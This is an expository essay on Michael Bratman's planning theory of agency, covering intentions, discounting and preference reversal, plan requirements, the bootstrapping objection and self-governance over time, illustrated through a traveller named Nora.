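# The planning theory of agency: how intentions coordinate conduct over time

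## Intentions for the future and the difficulty of acting over time

The planning theory of agency is an account, in the philosophy of action, of how people guide their conduct over days, months and years. The American philosopher Michael Bratman developed it from the early 1980s onwards. He argues that because people have limited time to think and a great deal to coordinate, they settle many questions about what to do in advance. He holds that the resulting intentions are mental states distinct from desires and beliefs. Other philosophers dispute this, and some deny that an earlier decision has any authority over a later choice.

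In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman describes being away from home and intending to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday. Suppose a traveller, Nora, is in the same position, and on Thursday she books the Sunday evening flight.

Before she booked, Nora wanted to be home for Monday morning and also wanted to spend another night with her friends. She knew she could not do both, but it was not irrational to want both. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) gives the example of someone who wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one. A person can have both desires without being irrational, but would be open to criticism for intending to do both.

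Nora also had beliefs, for instance that the flight leaves at eight. But a belief about one's own future conduct is not an intention. In an example from Speaks (2009), *Davidson on pure intending*, an unwilling drug addict may believe that he will take the drug but not intend to. Beliefs and intentions also have different grounds. A person may intend to get up early because she has a seminar to prepare, and believe that she will because her alarm clock is reliable.

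When Nora made up her mind, she formed a future-directed intention, which is a state of having settled now on doing something later. This intention belongs to a partial plan, since she has fixed the flight but left open how she will get to the airport. A policy is a general intention that covers a recurring kind of situation. A driver who never drinks before driving has one, and so does Nora if she never takes the last flight out before a working day. A resolution is an intention that a person forms partly to withstand contrary desires she expects to have. Nora makes one if she foresees that her friends will beg her to stay and that by Sunday afternoon she will want to, and decides on Thursday to leave regardless.

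### Three uses of "intention"

So far "intention" has meant intention for the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists this use and two others. One is the intention with which a person acts, as when Nora typed her card number into the airline's form with the intention of buying a ticket. The other is acting intentionally. Nora typed the number intentionally, but she woke the dog unintentionally with the clatter of the keys. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* shaped the modern debate, thought it implausible that the word simply has a different meaning in each case. Most theories of intention therefore try to explain some of the uses in terms of another, but they disagree about which to start from.

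The different uses of "intention" do not always apply together. People often do things intentionally without having planned them, as when someone waves to a friend across the street. The encyclopedia also gives a case that goes back to Anscombe, in which a man earns his wage by pumping water into the cistern of a house and carries on after he learns that the water contains poison. He has no wish to harm anyone inside, and poisoning them is no part of what he intends, but it still seems right to say that he poisons them intentionally.

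A common approach to intention starts with action. Someone who raises her arm to hail a cab wants a cab and believes that raising her arm will bring one. On the desire-belief model, she raises her arm intentionally because the action is related in the right way, usually taken to be causal, to that desire and belief. No further mental state is needed. Bratman calls this a "glue theory" because it treats talk of intention as a description of how desires, beliefs and actions are connected.

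Donald Davidson gave the model its best-known form in 1963. He held that when we say a woman raised her arm "with the intention of" hailing a cab, the phrase redescribes what she did by giving her reason, and does not refer to any state or event in her. Her reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The account is attractive because it covers two of the three uses at once, without any mysterious act of will between the wanting and the doing.

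Intentions for the future are harder to explain by relating a desire and a belief to an action, because there may be no action yet. A man may intend to write a book review before he has opened the book. Davidson called this "pure intending", and by 1978 he thought his earlier account could not easily accommodate it. He could not dismiss it as a special case either. Writing a review takes days, and a reviewer halfway down the first page intends to write the last page much as he intended to write the whole review before he began. If intending is a state of mind before anything has happened, it would be strange for that state to vanish once the work starts. So an account that leaves out intentions for the future probably leaves something out of ordinary action too.

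A defender of the older picture can reply that an intention for the future is just a desire joined to a belief. Bratman names Robert Audi, Monroe Beardsley and Paul Churchland among those who have reduced intention in this way, and Sinhababu still defends the reduction in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*. The obvious objection is that on Wednesday, before she had decided anything, Nora already wanted to fly home and believed that she could. Making the desire stronger may not help, since a person can want one thing more than any other and still not have committed herself to it. Davidson instead identified the intention with a judgement that the action is desirable outright, not just in some respect. Some followers of Anscombe question the assumption that Nora has not yet begun to act. We can say on Thursday that Nora "is flying home on Sunday", and on their view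 this is because intending to do a thing is already a way of being engaged in doing it.

Pure intending shows that a theory of intention has to cover people who have decided to act but are not yet doing anything, which an analysis of action alone will not do. It does not refute every version of the desire-belief model.

### Choices that fit badly together

A person who decides in advance can be at odds with herself in two ways. Suppose that on Friday Nora intends to catch the Sunday evening flight and also to be at a dinner in town at the same hour, knowing that she cannot do both. These intentions conflict at a single moment, so she violates what philosophers call a synchronic requirement. Now suppose instead that she intends on Friday to fly, on Saturday to stay, and on Sunday morning again to fly, having learned nothing new in between. Her intentions are consistent at each moment. If she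 has made a mistake, it lies in how her intentions change over time, and a requirement that ruled it out would be diachronic. Some philosophers regard even the synchronic requirements on intention as a myth, and how to state and defend diachronic ones is a separate puzzle.

The puzzle matters in practice because a series of choices can serve a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to serving them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls this a dynamic choice problem. Such problems have several sources, and only some involve a change of preference.

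In Warren Quinn's case of the self-torturer (1993), a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring ones. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. At every step he prefers to move up and take the money. Yet the highest settings are excruciating, and he would rather be at 0 with no money than at 1,000 with a fortune, so his preferences run in a circle. If he follows them one week at a time, he ends up at a setting he finds unacceptable, though he never chose against his preference in any single week. Quinn thought most of us resemble this man when we eat one more bite of food.

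Trouble can also come from options that cannot be compared. John Broome uses the story of Abraham, whom God commands to sacrifice his son. Broome assumes that obeying God and saving the child are such different values that neither option is better and the two are not equal either. Abraham may then reasonably set out for the mountain, and may just as reasonably turn back when he reaches its foot. But together these two decisions produce a definitely worse result than staying at home, because by then he has damaged his son's trust.

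### A worked preference reversal

The mere passage of time can also change what a person prefers. People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. In a preference reversal, a person changes which of two rewards she prefers only because one of them is now near. The encyclopedia's example is a worker who always means to save for retirement but, whenever it is time to contribute, prefers to spend the money on one last small indulgence.

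Whether reversals occur depends on the shape of the discounting. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* gives the two standard formulas. In both, V is the present value of a reward, A its amount, D the delay until it arrives, and k a constant for how fast value falls with delay:

- hyperbolic discounting: V = A/(1 + kD)
- exponential discounting: V = Ae^(−kD)

Suppose a person can choose between 50 units on day 10 and 100 units on day 15, and k is 1 per day in the hyperbolic formula. On day 0 the smaller reward is ten days off and worth 50/11, or about 4.5, while the larger is fifteen days off and worth 100/16, or 6.25. She prefers the larger reward and plans to wait for it. On day 9 the smaller reward is one day off and worth 50/2, or 25, while the larger is six days off and worth 100/7, or about 14.3. She now prefers the smaller reward, even though she has learned nothing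 new and neither reward has changed in size or date.

To find where the curves cross, let d be the number of days left until the smaller reward. The two values are equal when 50/(1 + d) = 100/(6 + d), which gives d = 4. The reversal therefore comes on day 6, four days before the smaller reward, when both rewards are valued at 10.

The larger reward is twice the smaller and always comes five days later, but this extra delay reduces its relative value more as the rewards get closer. On day 0, the extra delay divides the larger reward's value by 16/11, or about 1.45, so it is still worth more than the smaller one. On day 9, the same delay divides its value by 3.5, so the smaller reward is worth more.

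Under exponential discounting the same five days always divide the value by the same number. The ratio of the larger reward's value to the smaller's is 100e^(−k(d + 5))/50e^(−kd), which simplifies to 2e^(−5k). The remaining delay d has dropped out. A very impatient person, with k above about 0.14 per day, prefers the 50 units from the start and goes on preferring them. A more patient person prefers the 100 units throughout. For neither do the curves cross, as the figures for a patient exponential discounter show beside the hyperbolic ones:

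| Day | 50 units, hyperbolic (k = 1) | 100 units, hyperbolic (k = 1) | 50 units, exponential (k = 0.1) | 100 units, exponential (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 6.25 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 33.5 | 40.7 |
| 9 | 25 | 14.3 | 45.2 | 54.9 |

The hyperbolic curve came from experiments in which pigeons pecked keys for grain. Ainslie (2015), a psychiatrist who helped to establish it in the 1970s, reports that animals switch from a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one as both get closer. In people, the results depend on the reward. Subjects did not show the pattern when experimenters paid them small sums during a session, but they regularly show it for relief from a loud noise and for money at delays of weeks or longer. Kirby and Herrnstein's *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995) reports an experiment with these longer delays, in which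 34 of 36 subjects switched to the smaller, earlier reward as both delays shrank.

It is less clear that the curve explains the switching. Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, note that laboratory choices vary from trial to trial and with the wording of the options, and that in some settings the usual bias towards the short term reverses. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, found almost the same hyperbolic pattern in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay. They infer that even people who discounted exponentially would make hyperbolic choices, because of mistakes in working out what a delayed payment is worth. The published version, *Complexity and Time* (2025), covers only discounting over money. For health, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2014), in *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*,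 concluded that when people act against their healthy intentions, the trigger is often a cue in their surroundings or a change in their motivational state, and the hyperbolic formula has no term for either.

This matters for philosophy as well as psychology. If the person's preference on day 9 comes from an arithmetic mistake, it is easy to explain why she should keep to her plan, because she would be correcting the mistake. It is harder to explain why she should keep to it if she sees everything clearly on day 9 and really prefers the 50 units.

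Nora may be in that position by Sunday afternoon. Her friends are good company, giving up Monday seems a small sacrifice, and she can still change the ticket. If the reasons she had on Thursday still favour the flight, she can act on those reasons, and her decision seems to add nothing. If they no longer favour it, keeping to the decision looks like deferring to her earlier self, who knew no more than she does now. Davidson compared an intention to an "interim report", a verdict on present information that doesn't bind anyone once the information turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks the comparison is misleading because it hides the pressures on planners to leave settled matters alone. Theories of planning disagree about what, if anything, having decided yesterday adds to what one should do today.

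## Bratman's theory: what plans do and what they require

Bratman approaches this disagreement by asking a simpler question. Why don't we always just "cross our bridges when we come to them"? Nora could have spent the whole weekend without deciding how to get home, then chosen on Sunday evening based on her desires and beliefs at the time. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) built a theory of intention on his answer, and he has kept its main features since.

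Deciding in advance helps partly because deliberation takes time and attention, which are often scarce when the moment comes to act. On a quiet Thursday Nora can compare fares and look at her calendar. On Sunday at six, with a friend refilling her glass, she will do it badly or not at all. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, also point out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely it is that something will change and undermine the assumptions she is deliberating from. If Nora decides on Thursday, she can let that decision guide what she does on Sunday.

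Plans also help people coordinate. Bratman's spouse plans to meet him when he lands, which is hard to arrange if he won't know until Sunday evening whether he is flying. He also has to coordinate his own activities, since he can't sensibly agree to teach on Monday morning if he hasn't settled which city he will wake up in.

Predicting what a person will do from her desires and beliefs can't always replace a plan. If the people around Nora knew her desires and beliefs, they could sometimes work out what she was going to do, and so could she. But as Bratman observes, a person may have to choose between conflicting options that attract her equally. If a six o'clock flight and an eight o'clock flight suit Nora equally well, no one can tell from her desires and beliefs which one she will take. Once she picks one, others can find out which plane to meet, and she knows when to pack.

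All of this holds whatever a person's goals are, so Bratman calls the ability to settle on plans "a kind of universal means".

### From the decision to the airport

In his later essay *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman says that a plan settles a practical question, poses problems about means, filters the possible solutions and guides action.

To settle a question is to stop treating it as open. After Thursday, Nora no longer deliberates about whether to fly on Sunday, and she can base other plans on that decision. Bratman and colleagues note that someone who has planned to attend a meeting can typically reason from the assumption that she will be there. Nora can likewise accept an invitation for Monday lunch at home.

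A planner decides in advance only part of what she will eventually have to decide. As Bratman (2022) points out in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, people cannot work out every detail in advance, and often they would be foolish to try, because better information will turn up. A plan can be partial in two ways. It is temporally partial if it leaves some stretch of time unplanned. For example, a woman may have planned a lecture, a stop at the bookshop, a meeting and picking up her child from school, but nothing for the time between the meeting and the school. Her plan is structurally partial if she has decided to buy a book but not which route to take to the shop or which credit card to use.

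Structural gaps matter more to the theory, because they give the planner something to reason about. In Bratman's own example, he intends to fly to San Francisco on Sunday evening and has to get from his hotel to the airport. This is a problem for him only because of what he already intends, and that intention limits the relevant options to ways of reaching the airport. One option is a limousine that leaves in the afternoon, but he has also arranged to see an old friend then, so he rules it out without considering how it compares on price or comfort. He can still take a cab or a bus after the visit, and he chooses between them in the ordinary way, by weighing speed and convenience against cost.

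Suppose he decides to take a cab at six. When he sees that it is six, he will normally try to get one without having to decide again. In this respect an intention differs from a desire for a cab, which he might have all evening and never act on.

His prior intentions determine which options he considers, and his ordinary reasons, his desires and beliefs, determine which of those he chooses. The limousine may well have been the best way to the airport, but his intentions ruled it out before he compared the options. This saves effort, because it is usually much easier to see that an option conflicts with a plan than to compare the merits of several options. The same check applies to unexpected options. If somebody offers him a ticket on Sunday morning for a concert that night, he can normally decline without weighing the concert against going to bed. He still needs to be able to reconsider,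 because a traveller who never did would be in trouble the first time an airline cancelled his flight. How much it should take to reopen a plan is a large and separate question.

### Consistency, coherence and stability

A set of intentions can do these jobs only if it is in reasonable order. Bratman states three main requirements.

Plan consistency is the requirement that a person's intentions be jointly achievable given her beliefs. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman distinguishes weak from strong consistency. A person's intentions are weakly consistent if she could combine them all into a single plan that doesn't contradict itself. They are strongly consistent if she could combine them into a plan that she could carry out in full while all her beliefs were true. Nora's intentions to catch the evening flight and to go to Anna's dinner are weakly consistent, since nothing in the idea of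 a flight and a dinner rules out doing both. But they are not strongly consistent if she believes that the dinner starts as the plane leaves. Bratman requires strong consistency, other things equal.

The test is relative to a person's beliefs, so she can pass it and still be unable to do everything she intends. If Nora wrongly thinks the flight leaves at midnight, her intentions are consistent, but she will miss either the plane or the dinner. The result also depends on how detailed the plans are. Bratman and colleagues describe someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch and to buy a book afterwards. These plans may be consistent, since she can use a card, but they become inconsistent if she also plans to pay for the book in cash.

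Someone might try to evade the requirement by intending the flight and intending the dinner, but never the two together. The *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* therefore lists a further norm, agglomerativity, which says roughly that if it is rational to intend one thing and rational to intend another, it should be rational to intend both.

Means-end coherence requires a person either to intend, in time, the means she believes necessary to an intended end, or to give up the end. On Thursday, Nora can coherently intend to catch her flight without knowing how she will get to the airport. But if on Sunday evening she believes that she has to order a cab now or miss the plane, and she neither orders one nor gives up the flight, she is incoherent. She could meet the requirement by doing either, so she does not have to order the cab to be coherent.

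Philosophers who write about means and ends often consider only cases where exactly one means will do. Millgram, in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's 2018 collection of that name, objects that such cases are artificial and rare. Usually there are several ways to get something done, and a person who balks at one looks for another. Bratman's version of the means-end requirement accommodates this better than the simple version. It requires a person's sub-plans to be as extensive as she believes they need to be by now, and she can meet it by settling on any of several routes.

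Stability is an intention's resistance to being reconsidered. Unlike the other two requirements, it concerns how intentions behave over time. In Bratman's account, someone who has formed an intention will normally not reconsider it unless a relevant belief or desire changes, and to some extent she will resist reconsidering it even then. Stability comes in degrees and can differ between levels of one plan. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, describes a student who keeps to a plan to earn a law degree but switches from criminal law to torts. Her larger plan is stable and the sub-plan is not, which may be sensible if she has learned something about criminal law.

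Desires are not subject to these requirements. They may conflict, as Nora's did before she booked her flight. She can also want to run a marathon without wanting to train for one. But if she *intends* to run it in April, believes she must start training this week, and neither starts nor gives up the intention, we can fairly criticize her. Her desire for another evening with her friends can also come and go several times in a morning without any mistake on her part.

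Bratman explains the difference by the function of intentions. We form intentions largely because they help us coordinate, and a set of intentions that cannot all be carried out together is badly suited to that. Desires do not have this function, so it does not matter if they conflict.

People often reasonably try for two things that they know they cannot both have, which can make the requirement of consistency look too strict. In Bratman's example, an ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and shoots at a target in each. Both targets are hard to hit, and there is a prize for hitting either. He knows that the games are linked so that both shut down if he is about to hit both targets at once. It makes sense for him to try for both, since that improves his chance of hitting one. If trying to hit a target always involved intending to hit it, the player would have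 inconsistent intentions and would be irrational, which he plainly isn't. Bratman concludes that the player doesn't intend to hit either target, though if he hits one, he hits it intentionally.

A critic could argue instead that the player does intend to hit each target and is not irrational, so consistency is not a general requirement on intention. The case alone doesn't decide between this reading and Bratman's. But the player has not settled anything about either target, which favours Bratman's reading. He can't promise his sister the prize for the left-hand game or arrange his evening around winning it. If intentions are states that settle what a person will do, his attitude towards each target is something less than an intention. This won't persuade a critic who thinks "intention" also covers trying, but it does show that the consistency requirement applies to the states that settle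 what to do.

### Policies

Policies are also intentions, but they cover more than one occasion. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman imagines someone who enjoys wine at dinner but likes to work afterwards, and who finds that she can't work after a second glass. She adopts a policy of drinking only one glass at dinner.

Her policy does for many dinners what a particular intention does for one. It settles that she will drink at most one glass, so she normally doesn't consider a second. It leaves other choices open, such as which wine to have or whether to have any. She can also make other plans around it. Because she can count on a clear head at nine, she can promise a colleague comments on a draft by midnight.

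A policy also lets a person choose between patterns of conduct, which she may not do if she considers each occasion separately. The drinker in Bratman's example prefers a pattern of having one glass at dinner to a pattern of having two. But at any single dinner she chooses only whether to have one more glass that night, and one evening's work is not much to lose. Quinn's self-torturer gets into difficulties in this way, by comparing each setting only with the next. Bratman later addressed the harder question of whether the drinker may rationally keep to her policy on a night when she really does think the second glass would be better.

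### Framework reasons and the bootstrapping objection

So a prior intention affects what it makes sense to do next. Once Bratman has arranged to see his friend, the limousine is no longer among his options. In his view, an intention supplies only a "framework reason", which helps to determine which options are relevant and admissible. Ordinary reasons, which he calls desire-belief reasons, come from what a person wants and believes. She weighs these, including considerations of cost and speed, when she compares the options that are left, and the framework reason is not added to them.

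He draws this distinction because of the bootstrapping objection. If forming an intention gave a person a reason to do what she intends, she could give herself a reason to do anything simply by deciding to do it.

Smith (2015), in *One dogma of philosophy of action*, traces the standard form of the objection to Bratman's own example of a person who acts akratically, against her own better judgement. Suppose Nora judges that, everything considered, she ought to fly home on Sunday, but she weakens and decides to stay. To stay, she has to ring the airline and change her ticket. If her intention to stay gave her a reason to ring, that reason might be just enough to give her better reason to ring the airline than to order a cab. But by her own judgement the decision to stay was a mistake, and it would be very odd if she could improve the case for staying by making that decision.

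The example doesn't depend on weakness of will. In John Broome's version, someone is deciding whether to visit Paris, and the reasons against going slightly outweigh the reasons for it. He misjudges them and decides to go. If his intention added even a small reason to go, it could reverse the balance and make the wrong decision right.

On Bratman's view, nothing of this kind happens. Nora's intention to stay gives her the problem of what to do about the ticket. But if she reconsiders whether to stay, she has exactly the same considerations as before she weakened, and they favour taking the flight.

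The problem may seem to remain, because as long as Nora does not reconsider, her ill-judged intention will lead her to ring the airline just as surely as a new reason would have. Bratman can give two replies. First, means-end coherence rules out keeping the intention while neglecting the means, but Nora can satisfy it by dropping the intention. Second, Bratman holds that it is reasonable to act on a prior intention if it was reasonable to form it and has been reasonable since then not to reconsider it. Nora's intention was not reasonable to form, so although her plans are coherent, this principle does not show that it is reasonable for her to ring the airline.

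In his essay on personal rules, Bratman thinks that when someone does reconsider an earlier intention, there is a presumption in favour of keeping it, so long as she trusts the process by which she formed it. The burden of proof falls on the case for changing her mind. He insists that this presumption is not a further reason to weigh alongside the others, and he allows that a clear present preference for a particular alternative will normally defeat it.

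Many philosophers reject the premise he is defending. According to Brunero's *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, Mark Schroeder and Christine Korsgaard think that intending an end gives a person a reason to take the means, while T. M. Scanlon and Ruth Chang think that intentions do this only as tie-breakers, when the person has sufficient reason for each of several options and conclusive reason for none.

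Ties are a problem for anyone who gives intentions no role. If intentions are not reasons, one might say that the reasons for taking a means are just the reasons for the end. White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, argues that this has unacceptable implications where several options are rationally permissible. Suppose the six o'clock and eight o'clock flights suit Nora equally well, and she picks the eight o'clock. Her reasons for catching the six o'clock are as good as before, so on this view she has as much reason to set out early for the flight she rejected as to set out later for the one she chose. Bratman's framework reasons offer a position between treating intentions as reasons for action and giving them no role. Choosing the later flight does not make it a better option, but while the choice stands, it rules the earlier flight out of consideration.

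Smith attacks the bootstrapping objection itself, which he thinks philosophers of action repeat uncritically. He argues that weak-willed intentions are products of an agency that is working badly, so their failure to give reasons doesn't show that the intentions a healthy agent forms after sound deliberation also fail to give them. There is also nothing magical about the general idea of an attitude that creates reasons. Loving someone can give you reasons to act that you would otherwise lack, and perhaps some intentions resemble love in this respect.

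Smith seems right that the examples don't establish a universal conclusion. But he recommends only suspending judgement about whether well-formed intentions are reasons, and does not argue that they are. If they were, Bratman would have to accept another kind of reason to be weighed in deliberation, but he could keep his account of how plans focus deliberation. By 2009 Bratman had moved some way towards this view, arguing that an intention can sometimes give a person a reason to take the means to what they intend, and that this reason comes from the value of governing oneself.

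### The early case for planning

If an intention carries no weight of its own, Bratman needs to explain why framework reasons have authority, that is, why a planner should let her intention determine what she considers. His early answer was pragmatic. He assumed that practical rationality is fundamentally a matter of satisfying one's rational desires, and he argued that people who have limited time and need to coordinate satisfy more of those desires in the long run if they make consistent, coherent and fairly stable plans.

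This justification has two tiers. At the upper tier, we assess general habits of thought by their expected long-term results. At the lower tier, we assess a particular action by whether it comes from habits that pass this test. Millgram illustrates the idea with Timna, who plans to study for an exam for the next couple of hours and so does not think about films, the gym or a shift at the restaurant where she used to work. Suppose that a proper review of her options would take ten minutes, and that one time in twenty she would find something better by the equivalent of an hour. The average gain would be three minutes, which is less than the time the review takes. She is therefore better off with a habit of carrying on with her plan, even though she will sometimes study through an afternoon that she could have spent better.

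The calculation leaves out the benefits of being reliable. If Bratman knows that you do not readily reconsider your plans, he will be more willing to arrange lunch with you and to go out of his way to get there. Someone beginning a long book benefits from her own reliability in a similar way. She has to make sacrifices early on, and she can justify them to herself more easily if she knows that she won't reconsider the project at every passing difficulty.

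This is a persuasive argument for being a planner, though it rests on an empirical assumption about what planning achieves. It is less clear that it settles what the planner should do on a given afternoon. J. J. C. Smart raised the corresponding problem for rule-utilitarianism, the view that we should follow the rules whose general observance has the best results. Suppose that keeping promises is such a rule, and that you made a promise to a dying person on a desert island but would now do more good by breaking it. Smart thought that if you accepted the rule only for its good results, it would be superstitious "rule-worship" to follow it here. Timna is in a similar position if she can see, without a ten-minute review, that this is the one afternoon in twenty. Bratman replied in 1992 that a planner to whom this is obvious, and who has no special reason to distrust her judgement, ought to reconsider.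 He said his two-tier argument was meant only for the far more common cases in which people carry on out of habit without raising the question.

That reply deals with stability but helps less with the other two requirements. Suppose that on Friday Nora intends both to catch the flight and to be at Anna's dinner, knowing that she can't do both, and that on Saturday the airline cancels the flight. Her inconsistency has done her no harm, and she can still go to the dinner, which a more consistent person would have given up. The pragmatic argument explains why consistency is useful in general. It doesn't explain what was wrong with Nora's intentions on Friday, and most of us would say that something was. According to Millgram, Bratman came to think that he needed a further ground for the norms of planning, one that applies case by case, and he looked for it in the idea of a person who governs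 her own life.

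## How plans connect one agent's conduct over time

To explain what it is for people to govern their own lives, Bratman borrows Harry Frankfurt's idea of where "the person himself stands". Nora governs what she does on Sunday evening if her practical standpoint guides it and is coherent enough to settle what to do. Her standpoint includes her values, her plans, and her policies about how much weight to give various considerations when she deliberates. If she misses the plane only because she has fallen asleep on the sofa, her standpoint is not guiding her. Bratman wants to explain self-governance as guidance by the right attitudes in the right way, without supposing that an inner Nora stands back from those attitudes and controls them.

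### Managing oneself and governing oneself

Homer's Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. He heard the song and survived. Bratman counts this as successful self-management over time but not as self-governance over time, because the ropes stopped Ulysses from governing his own conduct while the Sirens sang. Nora would be managing herself in the same way if she arranged for her brother to carry her to the airport.

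According to Bratman, a person governs herself over time only if she governs herself at each relevant moment during that time. He means this as a claim about what self-governance over time is, not as a rule people ought to follow, but he compares it to a rule of ordinary planning. Someone who plans rationally for next week supposes that carrying out the plan will be rationally permissible when the time comes.

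But governing oneself at each moment is not enough, because a person could act from her own values on Monday and again on Tuesday without her actions on the two days being related. Bratman needs to explain what connects them.

### The plan-theoretic model

He answers that the connections are the ones found in any planned activity that takes time, a view he calls the plan-theoretic model. Nora's plan on Thursday refers forward to Sunday, when she will have to get to the airport. She orders the cab on Sunday as part of the trip she planned on Thursday, so her later plan refers back to the earlier one. Her intention to fly persists in between, and she fills in the details so that they fit together. Suppose instead that she had booked the flight, forgotten it, and on Sunday happened to buy a second ticket for the same plane. She might have governed herself on both days, but her Sunday purchase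 would not have been a way of carrying out her Thursday plan.

These connections resemble the ones that philosophers in the tradition of John Locke use to explain personal identity. On a Lockean account, Nora on Sunday is the same person as the woman who booked the flight because they are joined by a chain of psychological links, such as her memory of booking it. Bratman points out that a persisting intention is also a link of this kind, but his model concerns self-governance over time rather than personal identity. A woman who abandons every plan by the next morning may still remember making them all. On a Lockean account she may be the same person throughout, but on Bratman's model she lacks self-governance over time.

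### Sartre's young man

The model has a surprising consequence in a case Bratman takes from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man in wartime France must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French. Like Abraham in Broome's story, he faces values he cannot compare. Suppose he decides to stay, but later reconsiders without learning anything new and decides to fight.

Each time, the young man acts on a value that is really his and that he does not think anything outweighs. He therefore seems to govern himself at each moment. But he has dropped his intention to stay, and his decision to fight does not carry out any earlier plan. If he had stayed with his mother, his earlier and later intentions would have been connected. Bratman calls this kind of switching "shuffling" and concludes that the young man governs himself less well over time than if he had stayed.

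Abraham's change of mind at the foot of the mountain had a definitely worse result, but the young man's change of mind need not have one. If the young man has done something wrong, the wrong must lie in changing his mind.

The young man may have had a broader plan throughout, to give due regard to his duties of loyalty, and both decisions may have been ways of carrying it out. Bratman accepts that a higher-level plan like this can support self-governance over time, as it does for the law student who switches from criminal law to torts. If she now has conclusive reason to switch, continuing with criminal law would be mere stubbornness. The young man has no such reason to change. He could have kept both his broad plan and his decision to stay, and still have acted on his own values at each moment. Bratman therefore thinks that shuffling diminishes his self-governance, even if the broader plan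 preserves some of it.

### Acting together with oneself

Bratman first tried to support the model with an argument about the function of intentions. Sydney Shoemaker had suggested that the psychological continuity in Lockean accounts is what results when mental states play their normal roles over time. If the role of an intention is to settle matters in a way that connects a person's conduct, we should expect to find such connections in a planner who governs herself over time. But Bratman came to think this argument inconclusive. A critic could say that the role of intentions is only to connect conduct while the person judges that her reasons strongly favour the plan, a judgment the young man never made about staying with his mother.

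Bratman's second argument compares one person at different times with several people acting together. Other philosophers, including Edward McClennen, had suggested that a person's earlier and later selves strike a kind of bargain. Bratman objects that the earlier self will not be around to respond if the later one breaks it. He looks instead for similarities in structure. On his theory of shared agency, people share an intention when their individual intentions and beliefs are connected in five ways. He looks for the same connections in someone who decides in the afternoon on a strategy for answering interview questions, works out some of the details, and uses it that evening. The table compares this case with two people cooking dinner together.

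| Condition | Two people cooking dinner | One person preparing for an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Interlocking intentions | Each intends that they cook dinner, partly by way of the other's intention that they do so | In the afternoon she intends to use the strategy by way of her intention that evening; in the evening she intends to follow through on her afternoon intention |
| Responsiveness and fit | Each intends that they respond to each other and that their detailed plans fit together | In the afternoon she intends that the details she adds later will fit those she has already worked out; in the evening she intends to make them fit |
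| Interdependence | Each believes, correctly, that the persistence of each intention depends on that of the other | In the afternoon her intention depends on her expecting to keep it; in the evening she may know that she has it only because of what she decided earlier |
| Expected success | Each believes that if their intentions persist, they will cook dinner | At both times she believes that if her intention persists, she will use the strategy |
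| Openness | All this is out in the open between them | At both times she is in a position to know all this about herself |

The comparison is only partial, because each cook can affect what the other does next, but nothing the woman does in the evening can affect what she did in the afternoon. At most, her expectations about the evening can affect her in the afternoon. Bratman replies that in some shared activities, too, influence goes in only one direction. When several generations build a cathedral, the masons who finish the tower fit their work to the foundations, but they cannot influence the people who laid them.

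Bratman describes acting "together" with oneself as a metaphor, and does not believe that a person literally consists of several agents. Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, doubt that the metaphor supports his conclusion. They argue that someone who shuffles can be guided throughout by a single point of view. The young man's attachments to his mother and to the Free French may not have changed, and they gave him sufficient grounds for each decision.

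The comparison with cooking also fails when somebody stops. If Anna walks out halfway through, Nora can complain that she is left with half a dinner, but when the young man changes his mind, his earlier self is not around to complain. The analogy explains well what holds a planned activity together, but more argument is needed to show that a person goes wrong by ending one.

### A reason to be consistent in each case

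Bratman also uses self-governance to justify the requirements on plans. His earlier, pragmatic argument had trouble with Nora's conflicting intentions on Friday because they did her no harm once the airline had cancelled the flight. In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, he argues that people normally have a reason to be consistent and coherent in the particular case because they have a reason to govern themselves.

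On Friday, Nora plans to fly home and also plans something she knows is incompatible with the flight. It is therefore unclear where she stands on flying home, so her standpoint cannot guide her on this question. She falls short of governing herself on Friday, whatever the airline does on Saturday. Similarly, if she intends to run a marathon but does not intend to do the training she believes she must start now, it is unclear where she stands on the race.

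On this argument, consistency is part of governing oneself, so Nora's lucky escape makes no difference. Bratman told Stanford News (2018) that fitting plans together is part of thinking in a unified way about what one is doing.

Kieran Setiya has raised a difficulty for the claim that people always ought to be coherent. He imagines a smoker who cannot give up his intention to smoke, or his belief that he will smoke only if he intends to buy a pack. The smoker can become coherent only by intending to buy cigarettes. If he ought to be coherent, it seems to follow that he ought to intend to buy them, which is hard to believe. Bratman's answer, as Brunero explains in *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, is that self-governance gives people a reason to be coherent only where they are able to govern themselves. Bratman considers the smoker's intention to smoke a kind of compulsion,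 which would prevent him from governing himself where smoking is concerned. The smoker is still incoherent if he does not intend to buy a pack, but self-governance gives him no reason to intend it.

In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman thinks the requirements on plans would survive a planner's own reflection, because she would find that they track conditions of her self-governance, both at a time and over time. But this gives her a reason to comply only if governing herself matters to her. In *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency*, Bratman (2016) treats self-governance over time as an end that planners can have and that can also help them resist temptation. He does not claim that this end is built into agency as such.

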